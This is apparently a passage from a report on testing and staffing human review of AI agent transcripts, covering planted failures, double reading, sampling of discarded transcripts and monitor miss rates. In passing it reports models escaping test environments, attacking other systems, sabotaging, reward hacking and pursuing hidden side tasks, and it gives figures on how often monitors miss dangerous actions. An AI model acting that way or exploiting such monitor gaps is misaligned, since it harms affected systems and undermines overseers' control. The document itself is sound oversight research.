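The wrongly dismissed flags on Anthropic's training environments, mentioned earlier, are the best-documented case of human error in a developer's own pipeline. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flaws were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. A person had to rule on every flagged environment. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and, during the pause, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating.

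Anthropic doesn't report how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed, or why. Overload and too many false alarms are more likely explanations than the prevalence effect or automation bias. The prevalence effect doesn't look like the main cause because flaws in one environment out of ten would be common for any screening programme, and automation bias would have made reviewers accept the flags, not dismiss them. The company says it expects to work with the environments' owners to make its flags more precise.

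Such a mistake can be harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

Many review systems make dismissing a flag easier than confirming it, because a confirmation starts an investigation and a dismissal needs one click. This tempts reviewers who are behind schedule to dismiss flags. The developer can reduce the difference in effort by requiring a specific, checkable reason for each dismissal, as in the filter log. Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option that sends the case to somebody with more time, because without one they usually dismiss unclear cases.

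### Planted cases and richer queues

If reviewers miss failures because they rarely find any, giving them more to find should help. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. This doesn't eliminate misses, since undercover testers have got more than 70% of mock weapons past airport screeners.

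The laboratory evidence for most remedies is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It placed short bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets did no better than having two people screen each case.

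Adding common targets failed as a remedy because it didn't help people find the rare ones. A queue that mixes common failures, such as exaggerated test results, with rare break-ins will give reviewers plenty to report, but it probably won't make them better at spotting the break-ins. Planted cases should therefore resemble the severe failures.

To raise failures from 3.3% of the queue to 10%, the developer needs to plant 38 cases among the 517 transcripts, which adds about six hours of reading. In Caruso and colleagues' data, each percentage-point increase in prevalence was associated with a change in the criterion of about 0.05 standard deviations, so planting 38 cases would relax the reviewers' standard by about 0.36, or a fifth of the average prevalence effect. Reaching 50% would take 483 planted cases and nearly double the work. Planting 38 adds little enough work to be worthwhile, especially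 as the same cases can measure the reviewers' sensitivity, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

The feedback has to be selective. Telling people after every case whether they were right made the prevalence effect about one standard deviation larger, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that they had been right to find nothing. The developer should tell reviewers which planted cases they caught or missed, and about real failures that came to light later, but shouldn't confirm each harmless transcript they passed. Some researchers have exaggerated people's misses to make them more willing to flag cases. That worked in the laboratory, but a team that discovered it would stop trusting its feedback.

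Bursts are awkward with full transcripts, because ten would take most of two hours to review. A developer could instead start a day with ten excerpts, half of them from severe failures. At two minutes each, they would take 20 minutes.

The order of the queue also matters. Suppose reviewers read the transcripts from the highest score to the lowest, and 12 of the 17.1 failures are among the first 100. Prevalence is then 12% in the first 100 and only 1.2% in the remaining 417, and reviewers will soon learn that the later transcripts are nearly always harmless. It's safer to read possible critical failures first, because they are urgent, and shuffle everything else.

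### Two independent readers

The most established remedy is to have a second person read each case. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers examined without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers found 616 cancers and recalled 2,928 women. The second readers found another 82 cancers, an increase of 13%, and recalled another 612 women.

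A second reader finds fewer of the cancers the first reader missed than they would if the two readers' errors were independent. Suppose the two together caught 83% of all cancers, a figure from a Dutch study of blinded double reading. The first reader then caught about 73%, and an equally skilled, independent second reader would have found 73% of the cancers the first one missed. The actual share would be only about 36%, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see.

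*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the second reader can see the first reader's decision. It reports that sensitivity in the Dutch programme was 76% when second readers could see the decision and 83% when they couldn't. The paper's own data, from 1,119,191 women in England, show a smaller effect. At a woman's first screening, second readers agreed with 74.7% of recalls when they could see them and 69.8% when they couldn't. Seeing that the first reader had found nothing made no difference. Centres that hid the decision had slightly fewer unnecessary recalls but no clear change in the number of cancers found, and they may have differed from other centres in other ways.

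English centres, unlike the Dutch programme in that study, send every disagreement to arbitration by a third reader or a group. That probably explains part of the contrast, because arbitration can still catch a cancer that only one reader noticed. It also removes false alarms. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, a study of 401,682 women, the first readers wanted to recall about 5.1% of the women, and about 4.0% were recalled after arbitration.

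For transcripts, the developer should hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, which adds no work, and send disagreements to someone senior. It should not require both reviewers to call a case severe, because a failure would then be lost if either reviewer missed it, and the pair would lose more failures than a single reader does.

### A week's staffing

Suppose the million transcripts arrive every week and produce the usual queue of 517. Each reviewer catches 80% of the severe failures and wrongly calls 5% of the harmless transcripts severe. Two reviewers who read the whole queue independently will disagree on 53 transcripts. An arbitrator spends 20 minutes on each disagreement and gets 90% right. An investigator then spends an hour on every transcript finally judged severe.

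| Task | Hours with single reading | Hours with double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 517 transcripts at ten minutes each | 86 | 172 |
| Reading 38 planted cases | 6 | 13 |
| Arbitrating disagreements | 0 | 18 |
| Investigating "severe" verdicts | 39 | 22 |
| Total | 131 | 225 |

If each person spends 25 hours a week on cases and the rest on training, meetings and writing up findings, single reading takes 5.2 people and double reading takes 9. A team of six could cover single reading but would fall about six hours behind each week that someone was on holiday, so seven is safer. Double reading takes less than twice the staff because arbitration clears many false alarms before an investigator sees them.

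The benefit depends on how much the reviewers' misses overlap:

| | Severe failures found, of 20 | Pipeline sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 13.7 | 68% |
| Double reading, with misses overlapping as in the mammography estimate | 14.7 | 73% |
| Double reading, with independent misses | 15.9 | 79% |

Double reading takes an extra 93 hours and finds between 1.0 and 2.2 more failures, at 43 to 95 hours each. At the earlier price of $20 for a ten-minute review, each additional failure found costs at most about $11,400, which is easy to justify if a miss costs $1 million. Double reading is also a better use of the time than a longer queue, because reading the 517 transcripts just below the second grader's threshold would take 86 hours and find about 0.4 failures. But even if double reading finds 2.2 more failures, the pipeline stays well short of the 90% target for critical failures,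 because the two graders have already missed almost three of the 20.

A developer that can't afford nine people can copy MASAI and give only the riskier cases to a second reader. If the 200 transcripts with the highest severity scores contain 12 of the 17.1 failures, reading only those twice gives about 70% of the benefit of reading every transcript twice and takes 39% of the second-reading hours.

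The one-day target for critical failures also means that somebody has to be on duty at weekends, because a flag raised on Friday evening would otherwise wait until Monday. If 50 of the week's 517 transcripts are possible critical failures, that person will have about seven to read each day, which takes a little over an hour.

All of this assumes ten minutes per transcript. If each failure took 90 minutes to judge, as the sabotage in the auditing study did, one reading of the queue would take 776 hours and require 31 people. The developer could then assign a second reader only to the most severe class. It would probably gain more by shortening the task, for example by giving reviewers the same list of changed files, accounts and permissions that the graders get.

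## Testing the pipeline with planted failures

Most of the error rates in the running example are assumptions. A developer can measure its own pipeline's error rates by planting known severe failures in ordinary traffic, without telling reviewers which transcripts they are, and counting how many receive a correct human verdict.

### Why testing each stage separately isn't enough

GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts built to contain harmful actions) but not how many of those attacks the later filters pass on to a person. The two numbers can differ widely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so that users don't have to. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, then a slower check reviews only those, reasoning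 before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Generated data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real cases, the two stages together missed more than twice as many dangerous actions as the filter alone. The slower check removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions that reached it.

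Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results would overlook faults in how the stages connect. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers might have scored well in tests throughout the eleven months when a setting had switched them off for outside contractors. One planted conversation on the contractors' platforms would have exposed the gap, because it would have been neither blocked nor flagged in the logs. Instead, The Next Web reports, Anthropic had to retroactively raise its published assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

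Separate tests also don't account for competition for reviewers' time, so they can't show whether a case that reaches a reviewer in a quiet week would also reach one in a busy week.

### Running an end-to-end test

Before planting a case, the developer should write down the verdict and severity class a reviewer should give it. The developer then inserts the case where real transcripts enter the pipeline, with a plausible user, date and set of logs. If a planted break-in has no network log, for example, a rule that clears flags by checking that log can't apply to it, so the case skips a filter that a real break-in would have to pass.

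For each case, the developer records the last stage it reached, the verdict and the time taken. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

In the running example, the developer might plant 45 cases in a week's million transcripts. At the assumed error rates, the first grader would flag about 43, 38 would reach reviewers, and reviewers would judge 31 correctly. Those 38 can also serve as the planted cases that help keep reviewers alert, so the test doesn't add to the reviewers' reading.

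This works less well for traffic that the developer only samples. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the developer would have to insert 500 planted cases, on average, for a grader to examine one. It's more practical to insert cases just after the sampling step, multiply the result by coverage, and check separately that every source of traffic reaches the sampler.

In a small published test, Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. The test didn't measure whether researchers would have judged those four correctly. It was also run on an older system, and Anthropic has since expanded its offline monitoring.

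Reviewers can know that the developer plants cases, but not which ones or when. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how badly people can do when they aren't expecting a test. In its coding study, 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

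Approving requests during a coding task is very different from reviewing transcripts for a living, so the 13.6% figure doesn't apply to transcript reviewers. But the study suggests planting cases at different points in a reviewer's day, since tests run only first thing in the morning could make the team look better than it is.

### Where planted cases come from

Past incidents are the most realistic source of test cases, but there are few of them and somebody noticed every one. Anthropic collected its 52 real dangerous actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Failures that nobody noticed may well be harder to detect. Staff have also usually adjusted the graders since the incident. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found the four known break-ins again, but its designers already knew what those break-ins looked like.

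Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and plant transcripts of its work. In one test, Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged all three such models, but they had been trained only to undermine the company, without being trained to hide it. A monitor that recognises deliberate sabotage also won't necessarily recognise recklessness, as in the 2026 break-ins, where the models were trying to finish an exercise.

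A developer can get reckless behaviour by putting an ordinary model in a copy of a situation where another model failed. In Anthropic's replica of its misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A few dozen runs would therefore supply plenty of cases. However, the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. An attack inside a sealed copy isn't a severe failure under the definition suggested earlier, so a grader would be right to drop it. The developer would have to change the addresses and logs to show a real outside target before planting the transcript.

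Developers can also have people or language models write cases, which makes it easy to cover failures that have never happened. Such cases tend to be clearer than real ones, partly because of how researchers select them. To build *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set of 3,010 examples, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models opportunities to game a task. Because it's often hard to tell gaming from incompetence, they labelled a response as gaming only if two experts agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous cases that reviewers would find hardest. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) mixes misbehaviour that arose naturally with misbehaviour that METR asked for, so developers can compare the two.

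Test cases made by editing real transcripts keep the length and clutter of ordinary work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Keeping the rest of the transcript consistent with the edit is difficult. If someone inserts a command that deletes a database and changes nothing else, the transcript will still show the agent reading tables that should be gone. A grader might notice the contradiction or conclude that the deletion did no harm. The developer can avoid this by rerunning the model from the point of the edit, as Anthropic did when it studied how its models would respond to different evidence during the break-ins.

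For most developers, edited and rerun transcripts are probably the best bulk source of planted failures, supplemented by every suitable past incident. Developers should also make harmless edits to some harmless transcripts and add them to the traffic. Otherwise, graders and reviewers may learn to recognise signs of editing instead of the failure.

### Obvious and subtle cases

In medicine, a test's sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is in the patients used to measure it. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this spectrum effect in 1978. A blood test for bowel cancer had looked excellent in people with advanced disease but did much worse in people with early cancers, who are the most important to find through screening.

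Suppose a pipeline catches 95% of obvious failures and 50% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted failures are obvious but 80% of the real ones are subtle, the pipeline will catch 86% of the planted failures but only 59% of the real ones.

In Anthropic's tests, the monitor that reads only the model's output flagged 96% of conversations from SHADE-Arena, a test in which models pursue a hidden side task, but only 72% of a set of generated outputs. Anthropic says the monitor sometimes missed outputs in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which is subtler than carrying one out.

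But the 96% is for whole conversations and the 72% is for single outputs. If its errors were independent, a monitor that catches 72% of single outputs would flag at least one of two outputs 92% of the time and at least one of three 98% of the time. The difference in units could explain the entire gap. A developer should measure planted cases in the same unit as the failures it wants to catch, which in the running example is whole transcripts.

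Auto mode offers better evidence that realistic cases are harder. Its miss rate was 17% on real dangerous actions and 5.7% on generated data thefts. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, but its 95% interval, about 8% to 30%, is still entirely above 5.7%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Consent is probably an issue less often in generated data thefts, so the two sets differ in the type of case as well as in realism.

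OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, but OpenAI cautions that the test is easier than real use in several respects. The company also checks whether the monitor flags everything that employees report. One reader, commenting on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher, called employee reports "a pretty low bar" for stress-testing.

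Easy cases can hide a pipeline's poor sensitivity to hard ones, so the developer can ask someone outside the team to find the failure in each planted transcript and record how long it takes. The developer can then report sensitivity separately for failures found in under two minutes and those that took longer. Planted transcripts should also be as long as those in real use. Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor caught 87% of cases in one difficult benchmark, but 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first.

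### How many cases to plant

Each planted case is either caught or missed, so the developer can calculate an exact confidence interval from the binomial distribution. If the second stage catches four of five cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 28% to 99%. At a true sensitivity of 28%, it would catch four or more of the five only about 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's result therefore makes it unlikely that the second stage misses nearly everything, but it shows little else about the stage's sensitivity.

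Showing that sensitivity is high takes many more cases. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence that true sensitivity is at least the target:

| Planted cases missed | Target of 80% | Target of 90% | Target of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

The developer has to choose the number of cases beforehand, since adding more until the result looks good would make the confidence level meaningless. The number should also be large enough to allow for some misses. A pipeline with a true sensitivity of 97% has only a 17% chance of catching all 59 of 59 planted cases, so a developer who plants exactly 59 will probably fail to show that it meets the 95% target.

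It's easier to show that a pipeline falls short. If the example's pipeline catches 31 of 45 planted cases, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 53% to 82%. One week of testing is then enough to show that it misses the 90% target for critical failures, assuming the planted cases are no harder to catch than real ones.

These calculations treat the cases as independent, which ten versions of one break-in with different company names are not. The formula that Kohli used to count effective judges also works for variants:

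effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of planted cases, m is the number of variants of each original and r is the correlation between their results. If 60 cases consist of five variants each of 12 originals, and r is 0.5, they are worth 20 independent cases. Catching all 60 would then support a claim of about 86% sensitivity instead of 95%. The same caution applies to large public datasets. *StepShield* has 639 rogue runs and a catalogue of 127 incidents. If each incident accounted for about five runs, with the same correlation, the 639 would be worth about 212. Variants are still useful for finding out which detail causes a miss.

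### Dividing cases among types of failure

Suppose the developer can prepare 60 new cases a month and its definition of severe failure covers six types. If it plants 55 break-ins and one case of each other type, a pipeline that misses every mass deletion could still catch 59 of the 60.

A few cases are enough to expose a blind spot like that. If the pipeline catches none of five planted deletions, its sensitivity to deletions is very probably below 45%. Planting five accidental deletions might have alerted Anthropic to the problem with its second stage before the pipeline failed to surface the two real ones. But catching ten out of ten supports a claim of only about 74% sensitivity. A reasonable division is therefore five cases of each type, with the other 30 going to the most critical type, which would then have 35, enough to show 90% sensitivity if the pipeline misses none.

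The developer should weight the results for each type of failure by how common that type is in real use, rather than pooling all the planted cases. If the pipeline catches 90% of 35 planted break-ins and 40% of five planted deletions, it has caught 84% of the planted cases. But if real break-ins and deletions are equally common, its sensitivity across the two types is 65%. Since nobody knows the real proportions very well, the developer should also report the result for the type the pipeline catches least often.

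### A testing routine

The developer should keep a fixed set of known failures and rerun it after every change to a model, prompt, filter or threshold. Software engineers call this regression testing. The developer can mix these cases into the same stored day of traffic each time and run them through only the automated stages, so they take up no reviewing time.

A change can improve the total score and still lose cases that the pipeline used to catch. After Apollo shared its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the auto mode classifier more information about the code it was protecting. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Something similar may have happened when Anthropic let its prompt-reading monitor reason before giving a verdict.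 The monitor's score on synthetic dangerous transcripts rose from 92% to 100%, but the number it caught out of seven real transcripts involving recklessness or security risks fell from six to five.

For this reason, the developer should compare the old and new versions case by case. If a change loses 2% of the cases the old version caught, the developer needs to test 149 of those cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. Language models can give different verdicts on the same transcript, so running the old version twice helps show how many verdicts change by chance.

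A fixed set becomes less informative as staff adjust the graders to pass it. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 153,581 examples of good and bad behaviour and found that it improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to those examples. Rewriting a grader's prompt until it handles the same 149 cases could likewise improve it mostly on similar cases. The developer therefore needs new cases each month, prepared by people who don't work on the graders, and should run them through the whole pipeline, including reviewers. Once it has the results, it can add the cases to the regression set.

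With 45 insertions a week, each of the 60 monthly cases would enter the pipeline about three times and go to a different reviewer each time. The repeats help measure reviewers, but the automated graders will probably give much the same verdict every time.

Planted cases also need safeguards so that nobody mistakes them for real incidents. In the running example, adding 45 planted cases a week to 20 real failures would more than triple the apparent number of failures. A few people who don't review transcripts should keep a register of planted cases outside the pipeline. When a reviewer calls a transcript severe, the system should check the transcript's identifier against the register before anyone suspends a model or contacts an outside organisation. Nobody should decide that a case is planted because it looks like a test, since someone will eventually dismiss a real break-in for that reason.

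Automated graders can also learn the planted cases. Before retraining a classifier on reviewers' verdicts, the developer has to remove the planted transcripts. It also has to keep them out of the training data for any language model that might later serve as a grader. Anthropic excludes public test sets from training using canary strings, unique pieces of text that let a developer find and remove any document containing them. A canary string inside a planted transcript could reveal that the transcript is a test, so it should appear only in the archived copy. Published incidents are harder to keep out of training data. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which is a convenient test case now but will be a poor one for models that have trained on it.

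### Failures nobody has imagined

The main objection to testing with planted failures is that people can only plant failures they have thought of. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not anticipate the break-ins, though they cover them now. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution among the permitted targets. Staff who hadn't thought to test a model that way are unlikely to have thought of planting such a transcript.

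Other organisations' failures can supply some of the missing test cases. One of Anthropic's new tests, for example, draws on an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside testers also help. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about, though none were as serious as those it already knew about. Reviewing transcripts of ordinary use, as in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to write into a test.

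The developer can also roughly estimate how well the pipeline catches unforeseen kinds of failure by removing every mention of data deletion from the graders' instructions, along with any rules written to catch it, and rerunning the planted deletions. If the pipeline catches 90% with the instructions and rules and 35% without them, 35% is the better guess for the next unforeseen kind of failure. Even that is probably optimistic, because language models are trained on many accounts of deleted databases and may not have been trained on any accounts of the next kind of failure.

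## Estimating what was missed from the discarded transcripts

Planted cases show how a pipeline handles failures that somebody thought to plant. The real failures that the graders missed are among the discarded transcripts, which form two groups in the running example. The first grader discarded about 990,000 transcripts, which contain one severe failure, and the second discarded about 9,500, which contain 1.9 on average. The developer knows the size of each group but has to estimate how many failures are in it.

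### Verification bias

The developer can't calculate the first grader's sensitivity from its ordinary records. People have read only the transcripts it flagged, so it flagged every failure they confirmed, and the calculation gives 100% whatever the true figure is. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem, known as verification bias, in 1983. It arises in medicine because usually only patients who test positive go on to a definitive examination.

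Checking a few discards removes the bias only if the developer weights them properly. This is easiest to see with a common behaviour. Suppose 10,000 of the million transcripts exaggerate test results and the grader flags 8,000 of them. People check every flagged transcript and a random 1% of the discards, and find 20 of the 2,000 that the grader missed.

unweighted sensitivity = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 20) = 99.8%

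weighted sensitivity = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 20 × 100) = 80%

In this case, Begg and Greenes's correction amounts to the second calculation, in which each failure found in a 1% sample counts as 100. It assumes that, among transcripts with the same grader verdict, whether a transcript is checked doesn't depend on whether it contains a failure. A random sample of the discards meets that condition, unlike a set chosen because customers complained.

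The same correction is unreliable for severe failures. The first grader flagged 19 and dropped one. A 1% sample of the discards has a 99% chance of missing that one, in which case the weighted sensitivity is again 100%. If the sample includes it, it counts as 100 failures and the estimate drops to 19 ÷ 119, or 16%. The estimated number of misses is correct when averaged over many samples, but any single sample gives either 0 or 100 instead of the true value of one.

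### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have a standard version of this check, called an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones, so it uses software to discard most of the rest. Lawyers then read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what share are relevant.

Teams have good reason to check the discarded transcripts. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of a search system holding about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers using it believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Sampling the documents they hadn't retrieved showed that they had found about 20%.

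A low elusion rate can be misleading when failures are rare. In the example, one of the first grader's 990,000 discards contains a severe failure. If the grader had missed all 20 failures, the rate would still be only about one in 50,000. The developer therefore has to multiply the rate by the number of discards to estimate how many failures were missed, and compare that estimate with the number the pipeline caught.

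Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 random discards, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each, and finds no severe failures. If a share p of the pile contained one, the chance of drawing n transcripts without finding any would be about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence = 3 ÷ n

Here the limit is 1 in 1,000, so the first grader could have missed up to about 990 failures among the 990,000 discarded transcripts. It caught 19, so its sensitivity could be less than 2%.

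A larger sample lowers the limit, but slowly:

| Number of missed failures to rule out | Discards to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 990 or more | 3,000 | 500 |
| 100 or more | 29,200 | 4,900 |
| 10 or more | 256,000 | 42,700 |
| Even one | 940,500 | 156,750 |

The chance that a random sample includes one particular transcript equals the share of the pile that people read. For the last row, they therefore have to read 95% of the pile, so the graders save them almost no reading.

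These figures also assume that the reader recognises every failure. A reader who catches 80% could read the whole pile and still have only an 80% chance of finding the last failure, so no sample size would be enough. People reading discards may well catch less than 80%, because severe failures are much rarer there than in the normal queue. The developer can mix planted failures into the sample to measure the share that readers catch, then divide the limit by that share. At 80%, the limit of 990 becomes about 1,240.

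In the same 500 hours, a reader could cover 3,000 of the second grader's 9,500 discards, or nearly a third. Finding no failures would rule out eight or more among the 9,500, provided the reader would recognise every failure in the sample. On average, the sample would contain 0.6 severe failures, compared with 0.003 in an equally large sample of the first grader's discards. A developer with limited time should therefore start with transcripts that the first grader flagged and the second discarded.

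### Sampling where failures are likelier

The first grader's discards aren't all equally likely to contain a failure either. In the earlier example of a looser threshold, the 40,000 transcripts just below the original threshold contained 0.8 failures on average, and the other 950,000 contained 0.2. The developer could take most of its sample from the first group:

| Sample of 3,000 | Chance of including a given failure near the threshold | Chance of including a given failure elsewhere | Misses ruled out if it finds none |
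|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.3% | 0.3% | 990 or more |
| 2,000 near the threshold, 1,000 elsewhere | 5% | 0.1% | About 2,840 or more |

The second sample is about 13 times as likely to include the missing failure. But the limit it supports is nearly three times worse, because all the missed failures could be in the group it barely covers. A developer who mainly wants to find failures should sample heavily near the threshold, and one who wants to publish a limit should sample more evenly.

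With unequal sampling, each failure found has to count for more if it had a smaller chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection) over the failures found

A failure found near the threshold counts as 20, and one found elsewhere counts as 950, so a single failure in the second group would raise the estimate to at least 950. It would be reasonable to investigate such a case urgently and look for others like it, but not to rely much on the estimate.

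The developer can also sample more heavily from traffic that seems risky. Anthropic used weighted sampling to measure how often, during training, its models justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was only simulated. It sampled episodes from families of tasks and weighted each family's results by its total number of episodes. Across all of Mythos 5's training, about 0.025% of episodes showed the behaviour. In certain tasks that involved using a computer or website, the rate was about 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. A uniform sample of 3,000 episodes would contain fewer than one case on average, while 3,000 from those tasks early in training would contain about 20.

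That is enough to measure a rate. But even the overall rate of 0.025% is more than 12 times the prevalence of severe failures in the running example, and Anthropic knew which tasks to sample.

### Grading the discards again

People can read only a sample of the discards, but a different grader can go through all of them. Suppose the developer runs a new grader on the first grader's 990,000 discards and sets its threshold to flag 0.3% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then have about 3,000 transcripts to read, which takes the same 500 hours as the random sample. If the new grader catches half of the failures that the first one missed, and reviewers recognise 80% of those, each missed failure has a 40% chance of being found. If reviewers find none, the developer can rule out six or more missed failures.

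If the new grader caught only 5% of those failures, finding none would still rule out 74 or more, while random sampling with the same reviewers would only rule out 1,240 or more. But nobody knows the true percentage, and measuring it takes many known failures that the first grader missed. If neither grader ever flags a certain kind of failure, the second search provides no evidence about it. A small random sample is still worth keeping because the only kinds of failure it can't reveal are those the reviewers don't recognize.

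The new grader should be given different evidence from the first. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's break-in when it wasn't given the model's reasoning, so an obvious second search would be to run the monitor without the reasoning on every transcript the usual version discards. Anthropic has added an offline classifier to monitor its internal use of the models, with instructions aimed at incidents like the break-ins, while it works on making the main monitor harder to mislead.

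### Comparing two ways of finding failures

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching some more. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and it works for failures if the developer has two separate ways of finding them:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

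Suppose the pipeline finds 14 severe failures in a week. Staff and outside organisations report five, four of which the pipeline had also found. The estimated total is 14 × 5 ÷ 4, or 17.5. Since 15 different failures are known, about 2.5 remain undiscovered. This is equivalent to dividing 14 by the pipeline's estimated sensitivity, which is the four out of five reported failures that it found. With only five reports, the 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from 28% to 99%, so the total could be from 15 to about 50.

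OpenAI stated that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported. In a capture-recapture analysis, this overlap makes the estimated total equal to the number of cases the monitor found, so the estimate of missed cases is zero. The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of reports. Catching all of five reports would support a sensitivity of at least 55% with 95% confidence, and catching all of 30 would support at least 90%.

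But this assumes that the cases employees notice are no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest, which GovAI questions. Suppose there are 100 cases, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones, while employees report ten, all obvious. The formula gives 40 × 10 ÷ 10, or 40 cases in total, which would mean the monitor missed none, when it actually missed 60. Twice as many employee reports would give the same estimate if they were all of obvious cases too.

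The formula can also overestimate the total. If employees mainly notice missing files and the monitor mainly flags suspicious messages, few cases will appear on both lists and the estimate will be too high.

Calculating a separate total for each type of failure helps if each type has enough cases. Adding a third method of finding failures also helps, because the developer can then estimate some of the dependence between the other two. But adding methods cannot reveal a type of failure that all of them miss. OpenAI's comparison also covers only whether the monitor flagged a case. To estimate the sensitivity of a whole pipeline, the developer should count a reported failure as found only if a human grader in the pipeline had already judged it correctly.

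### Why correcting the flag rate fails

It might seem possible to skip the discards altogether. The developer knows what share of transcripts the first grader flagged and has estimates of its error rates, so it could work backwards to the number of failures. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula for this in 1978:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

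The first grader flags about 1.0019% of transcripts. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the formula correctly gives 20 severe failures per million. A tiny error in the specificity ruins the result:

| Specificity the developer assumes | Estimated severe failures per million |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | About −1,040 |
| 99.0% | 20 |
| 99.1% | About 1,080 |

At an assumed specificity of 99.1%, the developer expects about 9,000 false alarms. There are really about 10,000, and the formula counts the extra 1,000 as signs of severe failures.

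A developer who estimated the false-positive rate from 10,000 hand-labelled harmless transcripts would know it to within about 0.2 percentage points, which would leave the estimated number of failures uncertain by about 2,100 in either direction. Getting the estimate to within ten failures would take roughly 430 million labelled transcripts. Even if the developer knew the false-positive rate exactly, the number of false alarms in a million transcripts would vary by chance, and this alone would move the estimate by up to about 200 in either direction.

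The formula works well for common behaviour. If 100,000 of the million transcripts contained a failure, assuming 99.1% instead of 99.0% would raise the estimate only to about 101,000.

Comparisons are less sensitive to this problem. If the grader's error rates are the same in two sets of transcripts, its false-positive rate cancels out:

difference in prevalence = difference in flag rate ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

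Anthropic takes a similar view of the language-model graders in its study of the break-ins. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions and advises more caution about absolute rates from a single classifier. But even comparisons don't help when severe failures are as rare as in the example. If their number doubled from 20 to 40, the grader would add only 19 flags to about 10,000, too small a change to notice.

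### Combining human labels with a grader's verdicts

Angelopoulos and colleagues, who also developed conformal risk control, introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It uses a grader's verdicts on all the transcripts and human verdicts on a random sample. Counting a severe failure as 1 and anything else as 0:

estimate = grader's average verdict on all transcripts + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) in the sample

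The second term corrects for the grader's errors, so the developer doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity beforehand. With a large enough sample, the estimate is reliable even if the grader is poor, and a good grader makes it more precise. If 10% of transcripts contained a failure, 3,000 human labels combined with the example's first grader would be about as informative as 19,000 human labels alone.

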